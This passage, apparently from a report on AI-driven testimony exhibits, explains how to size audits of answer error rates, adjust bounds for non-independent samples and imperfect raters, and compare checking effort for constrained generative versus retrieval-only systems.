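Whether a 1 percent error rate is acceptable depends on the speaker and the number of visitors. The Roosevelt exhibit gave 457 complete answers in one logged period, so at that rate four or five would have been wrong. Such errors are tolerable in a remark about bears, but a survivor's exhibit with the same traffic would invent or distort part of her testimony four or five times over the same period.

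The rule applies only to the kind of question in the sample. If the 300 questions include 100 gaps and the system handles them all correctly, the audit supports a failure rate below about 3 percent for gaps, not 1 percent. Asking ten questions 30 times each doesn't give 300 independent answers. Claude Opus 5 made no errors in 1,065 quotations in the test by Zhang and colleagues. If the quotations were independent, the bound would be near 0.3 percent, but they came from 222 questions, so the real bound is probably higher.

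The rule also assumes that the raters notice every failure. If they catch only a share *s* of failures, the bound becomes about 3/(*ns*). Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 33 of the 68 unsupported answers in its test, or 49 percent. If a judge with that detection rate replaced the human raters, finding no failures in 300 answers would support only an upper bound of about 2 percent on the failure rate.

### The check for a retrieval-only system

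A retrieval-only system needs a much smaller audit, though it still needs one.

| What to check | Constrained system | Retrieval-only system |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the person's words? | A program can check quotations, but the other sentences are new | Yes, once staff have checked the archive and the playback code |
| Does the archive support the claims? | Raters judge every claim in the sample | Yes, as long as the clip keeps its original meaning |
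| Does the answer fit the question? | Raters judge every answer | Raters judge every answer |
| Does it stop at a gap? | Test with gap questions | Test with gap questions |
| What must staff repeat after a change of model? | Everything | Only the tests of fit and gaps |

Checking composed answers takes much more labour than checking clips. If 300 composed answers contain five claims each, raters have to judge both support and context for 1,500 claims, which makes 3,000 judgments. For 300 clips, they only have to decide whether each one answers the question.

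A retrieval-only archive is also finite, so staff can watch every clip before the exhibit opens. They can mark short answers such as "No, never" and have the software play them only for questions close to the one the person was originally asked.

The smaller audit may still produce an embarrassing result. Even at its stricter setting, Gutter's 2015 system played a wrong clip for about 10 percent of the questions that had a good clip available. A system with that error rate has only a 4 percent chance of answering 30 questions without a mistake, and almost no chance of answering 300 without one. A good constrained system could well make fewer mistakes on the same questions, but some of its mistakes would be invented testimony.
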